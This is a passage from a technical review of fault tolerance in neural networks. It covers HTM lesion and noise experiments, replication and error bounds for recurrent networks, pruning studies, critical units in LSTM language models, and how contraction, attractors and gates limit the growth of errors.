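Hawkins and Ahmad tested this tolerance on a stream that mixed random symbols with repeated six-element sequences. Because the random symbols were unpredictable, the best possible accuracy was 50 percent. The network reached that level after about 2,500 elements. They then inactivated randomly chosen cells and let the network go on learning. Inactivating up to about 40 percent of the cells barely changed accuracy. With more damage, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the surviving cells relearned the sequences.

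Two features of the test make the curve look flatter than it might otherwise. A comparison network with one cell per column, which can't represent context, scored about 33 percent on the same stream, so a damaged network could lose all its context and still keep two-thirds of its score. Learning also stayed on, so the curve reflects both tolerance of damage and recovery from it.

Cui and colleagues reduced the first problem and removed the second. They used four sequences of sixth order and four of seventh order, separated by single random symbols from a set of 50,000, and scored only the prediction of each sequence's last element. Before any cells were deleted, HTM could predict these elements perfectly, while a network without context would get about half of them right. They then deleted a randomly chosen fraction of the cells with all their synapses, switched learning off and measured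 accuracy over another 5,000 steps. Deleting up to 30 percent of the cells did not affect accuracy.

This agrees with the calculation for segments with 32 synapses, which predicts that only about 1 in 200 segments should stop responding at that level of damage. Hawkins and Ahmad's result at 40 percent is harder to compare because their segments typically had between 20 and 40 synapses, and the table shows how much the expected failure rate varies across that range. Damage of 40 percent would have little effect if most segments were near the upper end, though relearning could have produced the same curve.

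The calculation also predicts that, because of the threshold, performance will stay level over a long range of cell loss and then drop fairly steeply. With 32 synapses per segment, the share of silent segments rises from 9 to 43 percent as cell loss goes from 40 to 50 percent. A user who monitored only the network's accuracy would see little sign of damage until most of the reserve was gone. Hawkins and Ahmad, by contrast, list gradual degradation among the properties that a model of the neocortex should have.

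### 65,536 cells against 20

Cui and colleagues also lesioned an LSTM and an extreme learning machine on the same task. An extreme learning machine is a feedforward network whose hidden units keep random input weights while training adjusts only the output weights. Both networks lost accuracy rapidly after a small fraction of their units was removed.

The LSTM had 20 cells and the extreme learning machine had 200 hidden units, while HTM had 65,536 cells. The smallest possible lesion of the LSTM, one cell, removes 5 percent of the network. A 5 percent lesion of the HTM network removes about 3,277 cells, but only 2 of the 40 that represent any given element in its context. A segment with 32 synapses loses one or two of them, and it could lose 16 and still reach its threshold. The LSTM's ordinary training did not encourage redundancy among its 20 cells.

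HTM tolerates the loss of cells because it represents each element with 40 cells, and a segment can activate with any 16 of its 32 inputs. The total number of cells does not provide this tolerance, since a 30 percent lesion removes about 30 percent of every code regardless of the network's size. The spare synapses are a form of redundancy, although Cui and colleagues present the tolerance as a natural property of sparse codes and mention redundancy as something an engineer might add to an LSTM. Sparseness does contribute, because it keeps a low threshold from causing false matches.

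The comparison can't separate these two contributions, because the networks differed in almost everything else. HTM received each symbol as 40 active bits out of 2,048, while the LSTM and the extreme learning machine received 25 real numbers. Cui and colleagues had first tried the sparse input on the other networks, but it required too many weights and worked badly. The networks also had different learning rules and did not all start from the same baseline accuracy, since the extreme learning machine never reached perfect accuracy. In the published version of the paper, Cui and colleagues added a time-delay network, a feedforward network with a window of ten elements. It reached perfect accuracy, but they left it out of the damage test.

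Cui and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that fault tolerance depends on network size and training method, and that replicating a trained LSTM or training it with dropout might make it more tolerant. Their LSTM was neither replicated nor trained with dropout. The experiment shows that one large HTM network survives random lesions that ruin one very small LSTM, but not that LSTMs in general are fragile or that a dense code with as much redundancy would do worse than a sparse one.

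A more direct test of the explanation would be to lesion HTM networks that are identical except for having 20, 32 or 40 synapses per segment. If the threshold argument is right, the network with 20 should fail badly at 30 percent cell loss, and the other two should hardly change.

All the researchers on both papers worked for Numenta, which held patents relevant to the work and relied on private investors and venture capital. The company released the source code, so outsiders could check the results.

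### How one wrong symbol erases the context

HTM did much worse when Cui and colleagues corrupted the input. In their temporal noise test, they replaced the second, third or fourth element of each sequence with a random symbol. Accuracy on the last element fell to about 50 percent, whether the noise was present throughout training or began only after the network had learned the clean sequences.

The activation rule explains the fall. Suppose a random symbol N replaces B in A-B-C-D. No cell has predicted N, so N's 40 columns burst. N's cells have no learned connections to C′, so C is also unpredicted and its columns burst too. C′ and C″ are now both active, so the network predicts both D and Y and can only choose between them. One corrupted symbol is enough to lose the context from A, even though A arrived undamaged, because each step's predictions depend only on the cells active at that step.

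Spare synapses can't compensate for a wrong symbol. A segment with 32 synapses can still work with half of its inputs missing, but a wrong symbol removes about 98 percent of the expected pattern, because two random codes of 40 columns out of 2,048 share less than one column on average. Cui and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from spatial noise, which corrupts some of the bits in a single element's code. The threshold argument applies to spatial noise as it does to lost cells, provided most of the right columns still win the competition for the input.

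The LSTM did slightly better than HTM when noise was present from the start of training, presumably because its gates preserved some of the earlier context, but worse when noise was added only after clean training. The clean training data already contained random symbols, but only between sequences, where the earlier context was no longer useful. The LSTM may therefore have learned to discard context whenever a random symbol appeared, which would be a mistake in the middle of a sequence. The experiment did not test this explanation.

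Cui and colleagues say HTM behaves like a robust low-order model under noise, since its accuracy settled at the same level in both conditions. However, a network that has lost all its context scores the same. They list sensitivity to temporal noise as a limitation of the model and propose to address it with a hierarchy, in which a second sequence memory works over longer time spans and sends feedback to the first. A brief error would disturb the second memory less, and feedback from it could restore the lost context.

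### Tests outside Numenta

Bouhadjar, Siegel and colleagues (2022) ran the closest independent test of HTM's fault tolerance. In *Sequence learning in a spiking neuronal network with memristive synapses*, they simulated a version of the model whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, or spikes. Its synapses imitate memristive devices, electronic components that store the strength of a connection as an adjustable conductance. These devices can get stuck at high or low conductance, so the researchers tested how many stuck synapses the network could tolerate.

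The network had 1,800 excitatory neurons, 150 for each of 12 symbols, and learned four sequences of five elements. After training, about 20 of the 150 neurons fired for a symbol in a given context. Once the prediction error reached zero, the researchers fixed a random 10, 20 or 30 percent of the synapses at one extreme and continued training. They repeated each test on five networks with different random connections. The results were similar for synapses that switch abruptly between two strengths and for synapses that change gradually.

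| Synapses stuck | At high conductance | At low conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No effect | Errors at first, then full recovery |
| 20% | Lasting errors | Errors at first, then full recovery |
| 30% | Lasting errors | Lasting errors |

Synapses stuck at low conductance are the closer equivalent of lost connections. In the spiking network, even the smallest rate of these failures caused errors immediately, whereas Cui and colleagues saw none after deleting 30 percent of the cells. A likely reason is that the spiking network has less redundancy. Each neuron receives input from only a quarter of the others, so it has synapses from about 5 of the 20 neurons in an average pattern, compared with up to 32 synapses on an HTM segment. Learning selects neurons with more connections than that, but losing one or two can still bring them below the threshold. At failure rates up to 20 percent, the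 network could use other synapses instead. Bouhadjar and colleagues report that above this rate, too few alternative connections remained to rebuild the paths between symbols.

Synapses stuck at high conductance can cause the opposite error, making a neuron fire when it should stay quiet. They add to the neuron's input whenever their source neuron fires, whether or not the network has learned that connection, and enough of them can push the neuron over its threshold. The usual argument that sparse codes tolerate faults does not cover this one, because it is based on damage that only removes inputs. Further training did not help, probably because learning cannot weaken a stuck synapse.

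The spiking version is also sensitive to the tempo of its input. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) describes as critical the group's earlier finding that learning succeeds only if the interval between elements matches the time over which a neuron's predictive state decays. The original HTM model moves from one element to the next without representing time, so Numenta's tests could not have revealed this weakness.

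Other outside work concerns HTM's predictions more than its tolerance of damage. Padilla, Brinkworth and McDonnell (2013), in *Performance of a hierarchical temporal memory network in noisy sequence learning*, rebuilt an earlier version of HTM and compared it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, on a visual recognition task. They concluded that HTM could cope with noisy inputs. Their study predates the network that Cui and colleagues tested, so it does not confirm or contradict the later result on replaced symbols. Struye and Latré (2020), in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, compared how well HTM and recurrent networks forecast time series.

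Researchers have continued to build on the model. *A Neuromorphic Model of Learning Meaningful Sequences with Long-Term Memory* (2025), for example, constructs each HTM neuron from three simpler spiking neurons. But no outside group appears to have repeated the 2016 lesion comparison, with or without a larger LSTM.

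## Spare units and shared work in recurrent networks

Cui and colleagues suggested that their 20-cell LSTM might have tolerated lesions better if they had replicated it. Replication adds redundancy to a network with an ordinary dense code, and the protection it gives is easy to calculate.

### Copying every unit

The designer starts from a trained network, makes k copies of each hidden unit and divides every outgoing weight by k. In a recurrent network, the outgoing weights include those that lead back into the hidden layer. Suppose the original network follows

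h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t) and y_t = V h_t

where φ is the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output, and W, U and V hold the recurrent, input and output weights. After replication, each copy of unit i keeps its input weights from U but receives W_ij/k from each of the k copies of unit j. All copies of a unit start at the same value and get the same total input, so they stay identical, and their k shares add up to the original signal. The larger network makes exactly the same predictions as the original. It has k times as many units and k² times as many recurrent connections.

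If one of a unit's k copies fails, the rest of the network loses 1/k of that unit's signal. In a recurrent network, this loss recurs at every step and feeds back into later states. Take the one-unit network h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t, whose state settles at 2 when the input is always 1. If four copies replace the unit, each receives 0.125 times the state of every copy, including itself. When one copy fails, the combined recurrent weight falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and each remaining copy settles at 1.6. The output sums a quarter of each remaining copy's state, which gives 1.2, so losing 25 percent of the units reduces the output by 40 percent.

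For a recurrent weight w and a lost share f = 1/k, the fraction of the output lost is f / (1 − w + wf):

| Copies per unit | Units lost | Output lost, w = 0.5 | Output lost, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

A network with a longer memory needs more copies for the same protection. Losing a copy also shortens the memory. With w = 0.9 and ten copies, losing one reduces the effective weight to 0.81, so after ten steps 12 percent of an input remains instead of 35 percent. Units that saturate may lose less than the linear units in this example, because their output changes little when a strong input weakens.

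If one of k identical copies of a unit fails, a system that detects the failure can completely correct for it by multiplying the remaining copies' outgoing weights by k/(k − 1). This works because the copies are interchangeable, which units in an ordinary trained network rarely are.

### How many losses a network is certain to survive

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how many units a feedforward network can lose, whichever units they are, without retraining. The answer depends on how much accuracy the network has to spare. Suppose its output is within ε′ of the correct value for every input, and the user can accept an error of up to ε. If the network has one hidden layer and its units' outputs lie between 0 and 1, it is certain to stay within ε as long as

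N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

where w_m is the largest output weight, ignoring signs. A dead unit removes at most 1 × w_m from the output, so the spare accuracy divided by w_m gives the number of deaths the network can afford. With ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.04 and w_m = 0.02, that number is three.

Making ten copies of every unit reduces w_m to 0.002 and raises the guaranteed number of tolerable unit failures to 30. But the network also has ten times as many units, so the guaranteed share is the same as before. In the worst case, all ten copies of an important unit fail together.

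In a network with L hidden layers, errors can grow on their way to the output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the final error by

Fep = C Σ_{l=1}^{L} f_l K^{L−l} w_m^{(L+1)} Π_{l′=l+1}^{L} (N_{l′} − f_{l′}) w_m^{(l′)}

and the network is safe if Fep is smaller than ε − ε′. Here f_l is the number of failed units in layer l, and C is the largest value a unit can send, which is 1 for dead units in this kind of network. An error from layer l reaches the N_{l′} − f_{l′} surviving units of each later layer through weights no larger than w_m^{(l′)}. K is the steepest slope of the activation function and limits how much each unit can amplify a change in its input. The last weight, w_m^{(L+1)}, is the largest one leading to the output.

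Large weights raise the error bound because they enter the product once per layer. In a network with three hidden layers, doubling every weight multiplies the bound for a failure in the first layer by eight. Adding layers also raises the bound whenever K × (N − f) × w_m exceeds 1, as it usually does, where K is the slope of the activation function, N − f is the number of surviving units and w_m is the largest weight. With a slope of 0.25, 100 surviving units and a largest weight of 0.5, the factor is 12.5 per layer, or about 1,950 over three layers. Designers can lower the bound with smaller weights or flatter activation functions, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that the network may then need more units or more training.

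This kind of bound is even looser for recurrent networks, because each time step acts like another layer with the same weights. With 50 units, a slope of 1 and a largest recurrent weight of 0.2, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 10 per step. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 10²⁰, although the units in many such networks can only output values between −1 and 1.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the dead units have the largest weights, that these weights have the same sign, that the units are all fully active on the current input, and that their loss adds to the network's existing error. Random lesions rarely meet all these conditions. Suppose 100 units each output 0.5, half with an output weight of 0.02 and half with −0.02. For ten dead units the bound is 0.2, but losing ten random units typically changes the output by only about 0.03, because positive and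 negative contributions largely cancel.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, derived a milder bound on the average error by replacing each layer's largest weight with its mean absolute weight. This bound still ignores the signs of the weights, so it misses the cancellation. They also tried every possible lesion of a given size on random networks with four layers of four units each. When the units passed positive inputs on without an upper limit, the most harmful lesion caused errors about 100 times as large for the worst input as for the average input. Such exhaustive tests soon become impractical. Removing every combination of up to five units from a 48-unit network, and testing each resulting network on 60,000 images of digits, took about two months.

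### Random losses and shared work

In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) later analyzed networks in which each unit fails independently with a small probability p. They compared two extreme networks, each with n units and an input of 1 to every unit. One outputs the average of all its units, and the other outputs the value of a single unit. Both outputs are 1 without damage, and failures lower both by p on average. But the variance of the error is about p/n in the averaging network and about p in the single-unit network.

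With 1,000 units and a failure probability of 0.001, the averaging network typically loses about a thousandth of its output. The other network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all its output and is otherwise unharmed. The networks are the same size and perform identically when intact, so these measures can't be used to tell which is safer.

For trained networks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues approximate the variance as

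Var(Δ) ≈ p Σ_i s_i²

where Δ is the change in the output and s_i measures how strongly the output responds when unit i begins to fade. If the sensitivities add up to a fixed total S, equal sharing gives a variance of pS²/n and complete concentration gives pS². The variance therefore falls as 1/n only if wider networks spread their work more thinly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that neighboring units compute similar functions, so that widening a layer just makes it finer-grained.

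Ordinary training does not ensure such similarity, so they added penalties that push neighboring units to have similar weights. In networks trained this way to recognize digits, the variance did fall as 1/n. They also found that image classifiers with wider layers were more tolerant, but they compared only three architectures on a single image. Their analysis implies that width must also be balanced across layers, because one narrow layer can make an otherwise wide network fail.

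Extra units don't reduce the average error, which remains proportional to p however wide the network is. They also give little protection against a unit that sends a wildly wrong value, since averaging passes part of it on. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore run several copies of the whole network and take the median of their outputs. If each copy exceeds the permitted error less than a third of the time, the chance that the median exceeds it falls exponentially with the number of copies. In their digit test, the method needed 20 copies to keep that chance at 1 in 100,000. Separate copies would also suit recurrent networks, because each keeps its own hidden state, so a fault in one cannot spread to the others through recurrent connections.

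### Conflicting claims about built-in tolerance

Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks spread work across their units without being made to, and *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* reviews several of the older claims. Moore argued that neural computers would need high-quality parts because they contain so many of them. But Mozer showed that some units could be removed without harm, and Tai found that Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks that store patterns, could tolerate losses of up to 40 percent. Von Seelen and Mallot doubted that networks have any spare capacity and suggested that networks use all their resources to balance accuracy against computing time.

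Carter and Segee's results help to explain the conflict. They found that pruning multilayer networks often did not make them significantly less fault tolerant, which suggests that the pruned units in those cases were not protecting the network. A unit that contributes nothing to the output can fail without harm, but it can't replace one that does contribute. Segee and colleagues also found that tolerance depended on the training algorithm and even on the network's initial state. Nijhuis and colleagues concluded that designers have to choose a training scheme that produces tolerance.

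El Mhamdi and Guerraoui likewise see no reason to expect a network to tolerate faults unless it was designed to. If losing some units made no difference, the designer could have left them out. In practice nobody knows the smallest number of units that would suffice, so most networks have more than they need. Experiments are needed to find out how training uses the extra units.

Some of the disagreement also comes from differing definitions. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* reserves "fault tolerance" for networks that keep working properly after a failure and uses "graceful degradation" for those that perform somewhat worse. A network whose accuracy drops from 95 to 90 percent could count as fault tolerant or not, depending on the definition.

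### Cutting connections in trained networks

In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) studied small recurrent networks, most with 50 units. The networks received noisy pulses and had to respond 20 milliseconds later. In a timing task, the networks reproduced the pulse, and in the logic tasks, they computed AND, OR, XOR or NOT on their inputs. In a memory task, one input switched the output on, another switched it off, and the network had to hold the latest setting. Another task required a 30-hertz oscillation after each pulse.

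To study the effect of network size, Jarne and Laje lengthened the delay in the timing task to 150 milliseconds, which few 50-unit networks could manage. Performance improved with more units up to about 200 and then leveled off. They trained a new set of networks at each size, so this result shows how many units the task requires, not what happens when a trained network loses units.

They tested damage by removing connections rather than units, setting connections to zero, starting with the weakest, in ten networks trained on AND, each with 2,500 recurrent connections. The output deteriorated once the weakest 14 percent were gone, and at 20 percent the networks stopped working correctly. Removing only positive or only negative connections also disrupted the networks.

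Failure at 20 percent is surprisingly early because, if the weights follow a bell curve, the weakest 20 percent account for only about 0.4 percent of the sum of the squared weights. The decline from 14 to 20 percent is also rather steep for what the paper's title calls "graceful degradation". Without a random lesion of the same size for comparison, it is unclear whether these networks are fragile in general or depend particularly on their weak connections.

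Larger networks can do much better. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) removed recurrent connections from 512-unit networks trained on eight tasks involving memory, timing and sequence production. Accuracy was still well above chance after they removed the weakest 60 percent of connections. These networks also differed from Jarne and Laje's in their tasks and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

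Random removal was far more damaging, and accuracy collapsed almost to chance even at low levels of loss. Senthil and Chaudhuri then tried the rescaling that dropout uses, strengthening the surviving connections by the inverse of the share that remained. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that the networks kept, averaged over losses from 10 to 80 percent, with no retraining:

| Connections removed | Survivors unchanged | Survivors strengthened |
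|---|---|---|
| At random | 9% | 65% |
| Weakest first | 69% | 8% |

The replication arithmetic may explain why strengthening the remaining connections has opposite effects in the two rows. Removing half of the connections at random roughly halves the feedback that sustains the hidden state, and doubling the rest restores its average strength. Removing the weakest half preserves most of the feedback, so doubling the rest makes the feedback much too strong. If so, much of the damage from random lesions in these networks comes from weakened feedback, and a system could partly repair it knowing only how many connections had failed.

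The repair is incomplete because some connections matter more than others. Noise-prune, the pruning rule that Senthil and Chaudhuri tested, scores a positive connection by its weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two units' activities. If two units fluctuate together, the connection between them is probably redundant, because other paths link them or they share inputs. The rule keeps each connection with a probability p based on its score and multiplies the weights it keeps by 1/p. Networks pruned this way kept 86 percent of their accuracy on average, and capping the multiplier at 3.7 added nearly 3 points. A trained network can therefore have many redundant connections and still collapse under random damage, because the damage is not limited to those connections.

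Studies of echo state networks also choose which units to remove. *Rethinking Reservoir Pruning* (2026) ranks the 1,000 units of a reservoir by how much they contribute to its dominant dynamics and removes the lowest 200. This reduced the average forecasting error, though the results for wind and solar data were very uncertain. *Centrality-Based Pruning for Efficient Echo State Networks* (2026) selects units by their position in the network of connections and reports removing many of them without a loss of accuracy. Both papers show that reservoirs contain dispensable units, but neither measures how well a reservoir would survive random failures.

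Pruning may also remove the spare capacity that would otherwise absorb damage. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) describes networks that have few connections throughout training. Removing just 3 to 10 percent of these connections in order of weight often reduced accuracy to its minimum.

### Two units out of 1,300

Training can concentrate work in a few units of an LSTM language model. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined a model with 1,300 units in two layers, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They tested whether it predicted the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb must agree with "boys", not the closer noun "car". They then silenced each unit in turn and repeated the test.

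Only two units, when silenced, consistently brought accuracy on the harder sentences down to around chance (50 percent). Silencing unit 776 reduced accuracy only on sentences with a plural subject, and silencing unit 988 reduced it only on those with a singular subject.

| Start of sentence and correct verb | Unit silenced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
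| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |

These units are important because of how their gates work. When the subject arrives, the input gate opens and the unit stores the subject's number. The input gate then closes to keep out the next noun's number, while the forget gate stays open and preserves the stored value until the verb. Many other units also store number, but they switch to the number of each new noun. They are enough for simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", on which no single lesion reduced accuracy by as much as 10 points, but they give the network almost no redundancy on the hard sentences.

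On a standard set of natural sentences, silencing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but silencing unit 988 had no comparable effect. A test with only natural sentences would therefore have missed unit 988, one of the two critical units. A random lesion of 1 percent of the units has a 98 percent chance of missing both.

This concentration appeared across training runs. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the test on 20 Italian models of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much harm silencing each one alone caused, then silenced the top one, two, three and so on together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, every model fell to chance after losing fewer than four units, and the average model did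 so after losing two. With further losses, accuracy dropped below chance because the models favored the singular. Gender agreement depended on similarly few units. After three losses, average accuracy on adjectives that had to match the subject's gender was 52 to 56 percent.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) later found similar concentration in a network whose activity looked widely shared. Hawes and Nolan trained a recurrent network to control an agent on a virtual track, with a reward for stopping in a certain zone. On half the trials, the agent had no cue and had to work out its position by adding up its past speeds. Most units contributed to several of the network's main activity patterns, but changing the output of fewer than 2 percent of the units, chosen for their effect on behavior, predictably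 shifted where the agent stopped. Hawes and Nolan had to change more units when they chose them by their contribution to the main activity patterns instead. A unit's activity therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm losing it would do.

Hawes and Nolan also split the recurrent weights into components ordered by strength. At the speeds used in training, the five strongest components were enough to earn more than 75 percent of the rewards. But when they halved the speeds, a network with only its 128 strongest components earned no rewards on trials without a cue. The weaker components had been correcting position errors caused by changes in speed, so a lesion test at the training speeds would have made them seem much less important than they were.

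## Stable dynamics that shrink errors over time

The weak components in Hawes and Nolan's network mattered because they kept position errors from building up. Whether errors build up in a recurrent network depends on how each step changes the error already in the hidden state and how much new error arrives.

### How large an error can grow

Compare a disturbed network with an undisturbed copy that reads the correct input, and let e_t be the distance between their hidden states at step t. Suppose each step multiplies the existing distance by at most L, and faults or noise add at most d. Then

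e_t ≤ L e_{t−1} + d

If the two copies start in the same state, the distance is at most d after one step, d + Ld after two, and d + Ld + L²d after three. After t steps,

e_t ≤ d (1 + L + L² + … + L^{t−1}) = d (1 − L^t) / (1 − L)

If L is less than 1, the error bound stays below d/(1 − L) however long the sequence is. With d = 0.05 and L = 0.5, the bound goes from 0.05 to 0.075 to 0.0875 and never reaches 0.1. With L = 0.9, it approaches 0.5. At L = 1, the bound grows without limit, and the error can reach 5 after 100 steps.

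A small L limits the effect of noise but, like a low recurrent weight, also erases memories. Suppose A and X leave a linear unit in states that differ by 1. After k shared elements, such as B and C, the difference is L^k. Noise can move each state by up to d/(1 − L), so the two states are certain to remain distinguishable only if L^k is greater than 2d/(1 − L).

| L | Error ceiling, d = 0.05 | Input left after 10 steps | Shared elements bridged, d = 0.05 | Shared elements bridged, d = 0.005 |
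|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 11% | 3 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 35% | None | 21 |

Slow fading helps only if the noise is small. At the higher noise level, the unit with L = 0.9 keeps so many old errors that it can't reliably separate A from X.

*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for echo state networks: as the multiplier L approaches 1, memory lengthens but sensitivity to noise grows as 1/(1 − L). *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that networks with shrinking dynamics recall recent inputs more accurately than old ones, and that this fading can prevent catastrophic forgetting when the input never ends.

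L has to cover the worst direction an error can take, and a network's long-run decay rate may not reveal how much an error grows in that direction. For example, two linear units might each keep half their own value per step, while the second also sends five times its value to the first. Any error eventually shrinks toward zero, but an error of 1 in the second unit causes an error of 5 in the first at the next step, and the first unit's error is still 3.75 two steps after that. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) reports that repeated use of the same recurrent weights can amplify noise in this way. Among networks optimized to recall a stimulus, those that used the least activity to do it were the most sensitive to noise.

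If L in the recursion is below 1, two copies that read the same input converge from any starting states, which is called contraction. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) uses contraction to make networks forget an arbitrary starting state, and its condition can apply to both LSTMs and state space models. A transient fault in the hidden state is in effect a wrong starting state, so contraction repairs it. But *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which presents a method for adapting robot controllers, points out that contraction alone does not limit the effect of a wrong input, which also depends on d. If the input weight is 10, a sensor error of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the state at every step, and the ceiling at L = 0.5 is 1 instead of 0.1.

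### Memories that do not fade

Unlike a linear unit, a nonlinear one can shrink errors and still hold a memory indefinitely. Consider a unit with no input that follows

h_t = tanh(2 h_{t−1})

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two states, about 0.957 and −0.957, reproduce themselves at every step. They are attractors, states to which nearby states return. Close to either one, each step multiplies an error by about 0.17. If noise pushes the unit from 0.957 down to 0.5, its next values are 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95. If noise pushes it to −0.1, the unit settles at −0.957 instead, and the stored bit stays wrong.

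The unit can hold one bit forever, but it can't hold values between its two states. Some networks can hold intermediate values by using a continuous range of attractors, but this leaves some errors uncorrected. In *Storage fidelity for sequence memory in the hippocampal circuit*, Bayati, Neher and colleagues (2018) simulated a sheet of neurons on which a bump of activity moved from place to place. The network removed noise that distorted the bump, but it could not correct a bump in the wrong place, because the bump was about equally stable everywhere.

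Another of their networks learned to link each pattern of activity to the next. When they started it from a cue whose correlation with the original was only 0.4, it recovered and recalled the rest of the sequence almost perfectly. It lost this ability when external input alone determined the patterns, which then resembled one another too closely.

### Sequence attractors

A sequence attractor extends the idea from a single state to a whole series. If a disturbance pushes the network off the series, later steps bring it back. Lu and Wu (2024), in *Learning Sequence Attractors in Recurrent Networks with Hidden Neurons*, trained networks of units with values of 1 or −1 to store such sequences. The visible units ξ display the current pattern, and the hidden units ζ compute the next one:

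ζ(t) = sign(U ξ(t)) and ξ(t+1) = sign(V ζ(t))

A network without hidden units cannot produce some sequences. For example, two visible units cannot cycle through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first unit's next value would have to be 1 exactly when the two current values agree, which a threshold on a weighted sum cannot compute.

Training continues until every unit's total input lies on the correct side of zero by at least a margin κ. Flipping n hidden units changes a visible unit's total input by at most 2n times the largest weight in V. If this change is less than κ, the next pattern is exactly right, so the error is gone after one step. With κ = 1 and a largest weight of 0.02, the network could tolerate any 24 flipped hidden units. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's guarantee for dead units has the same form: spare accuracy divided by the largest weight.

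Lu and Wu tested networks with 100 visible and 500 hidden units on random repeating sequences. They flipped 10 of the visible units in the first pattern and counted a trial as a success if the network eventually reproduced the entire sequence without error. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded.

| Sequence length | Both weight matrices trained | Only V trained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 100 |
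| 50 | 100 | 66 |
| 60 | 99 | 19 |
| 70 | 88 | 8 |
| 80 | 52 | 2 |
| 90 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

At length 70, adding hidden units raised the number of successful trials from 10 with 100 units to 85 with 300 and 97 with 1,000. A second set of trials with 500 hidden units gave 94 successes instead of 88, so differences of a few points mean little. Making the hidden code sparser did not noticeably increase the number of patterns the network could store.

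The failures on long sequences are hard to interpret because Lu and Wu give no success counts for uncorrupted starting patterns. The network may never have learned these sequences, and Lu and Wu suspect that their learning algorithm is not optimal. They also corrupted only the first pattern, so the network had the rest of the trial to recover without further corruption.

Murer and Loeliger (2020), in *Online Memorization of Random Firing Sequences by a Recurrent Neural Network*, analyzed the opposite case, in which recall starts from an exact pattern but a disturbance can affect every neuron at every step. Each of n neurons fires if its weighted input plus the disturbance reaches a threshold

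θ = n p (1 − p) / 4

where p is the share of neurons that fire in an average pattern. The disturbance can be anything up to a fraction η of the threshold. Murer and Loeliger proved that, after seeing a random sequence just once, the network will almost certainly reproduce it without error if n is large and the number of patterns is at most

(1/8) (1 − η)² p² (1 − p)² n / (2 ln n)

For a million neurons with half of them active, this allows 216 patterns if the disturbance can reach an eighth of the threshold, but only 70 if it can reach half. Errors don't accumulate, because a disturbance too small to move any neuron across its threshold doesn't affect the next pattern. The result does not show that the network could recover if a neuron fired wrongly.

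Martinez, Lansner and Herman (2019), in *Probabilistic associative learning suffices for learning the temporal structure of multiple sequences*, added random noise throughout recall. Longer sequences failed more often because each transition could fail. If each transition were 99 percent reliable, a sequence with 10 transitions would succeed about 90 percent of the time, and one with 70 about half the time. Dividing the patterns among more modules made recall more robust, because modules that had made the correct transition helped the others make it too.

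The modules could not protect context in the same way. When two sequences shared identical patterns in the middle, as A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y do, the noise-free network could continue correctly after up to eight shared patterns, but in most cases even a little noise made it fail. Each pattern is an attractor, but the only trace of how the sequence began is a leftover current that fades over time. The network therefore corrects errors in the patterns but not in the information it needs to choose between D and Y. Lu and Wu's network can't store both sequences, because each pattern completely determines the next.

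### Gates as noise filters

An attractor corrects an error that has already entered the hidden state. A gate can keep the error out. The memory cell of an LSTM follows

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

where g_t is the proposed new content, i_t the input gate and f_t the forget gate. Suppose the cell holds 1 and a corrupted input proposes −1. With f = 0.98 and i = 0.02, the cell still holds 0.96 afterward. With f = 0.1 and i = 0.9 it holds −0.8, so the corrupted input has replaced the memory.

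An LSTM computes its gates from the current input and the previous hidden state, so it can learn to reject a temperature of 80 degrees that follows one of 21, even if 80 would be plausible in another context. But an error in the hidden state can also make the next gate values wrong. The gates have to learn what to reject during training, which may be why the LSTM in Cui and colleagues' experiment handled replaced symbols better when the replacements were present from the start.

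Mamba controls writing and forgetting together. In the simplified form that *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) uses, a single gate g_t between 0 and 1 sets both:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t b_t x_t

The gate corresponds to Mamba's input-dependent step size. A large step replaces most of the state with the new input, while a small step lets in little of the input. If a corrupted element produces a small step, the memory survives, as in the first LSTM example.

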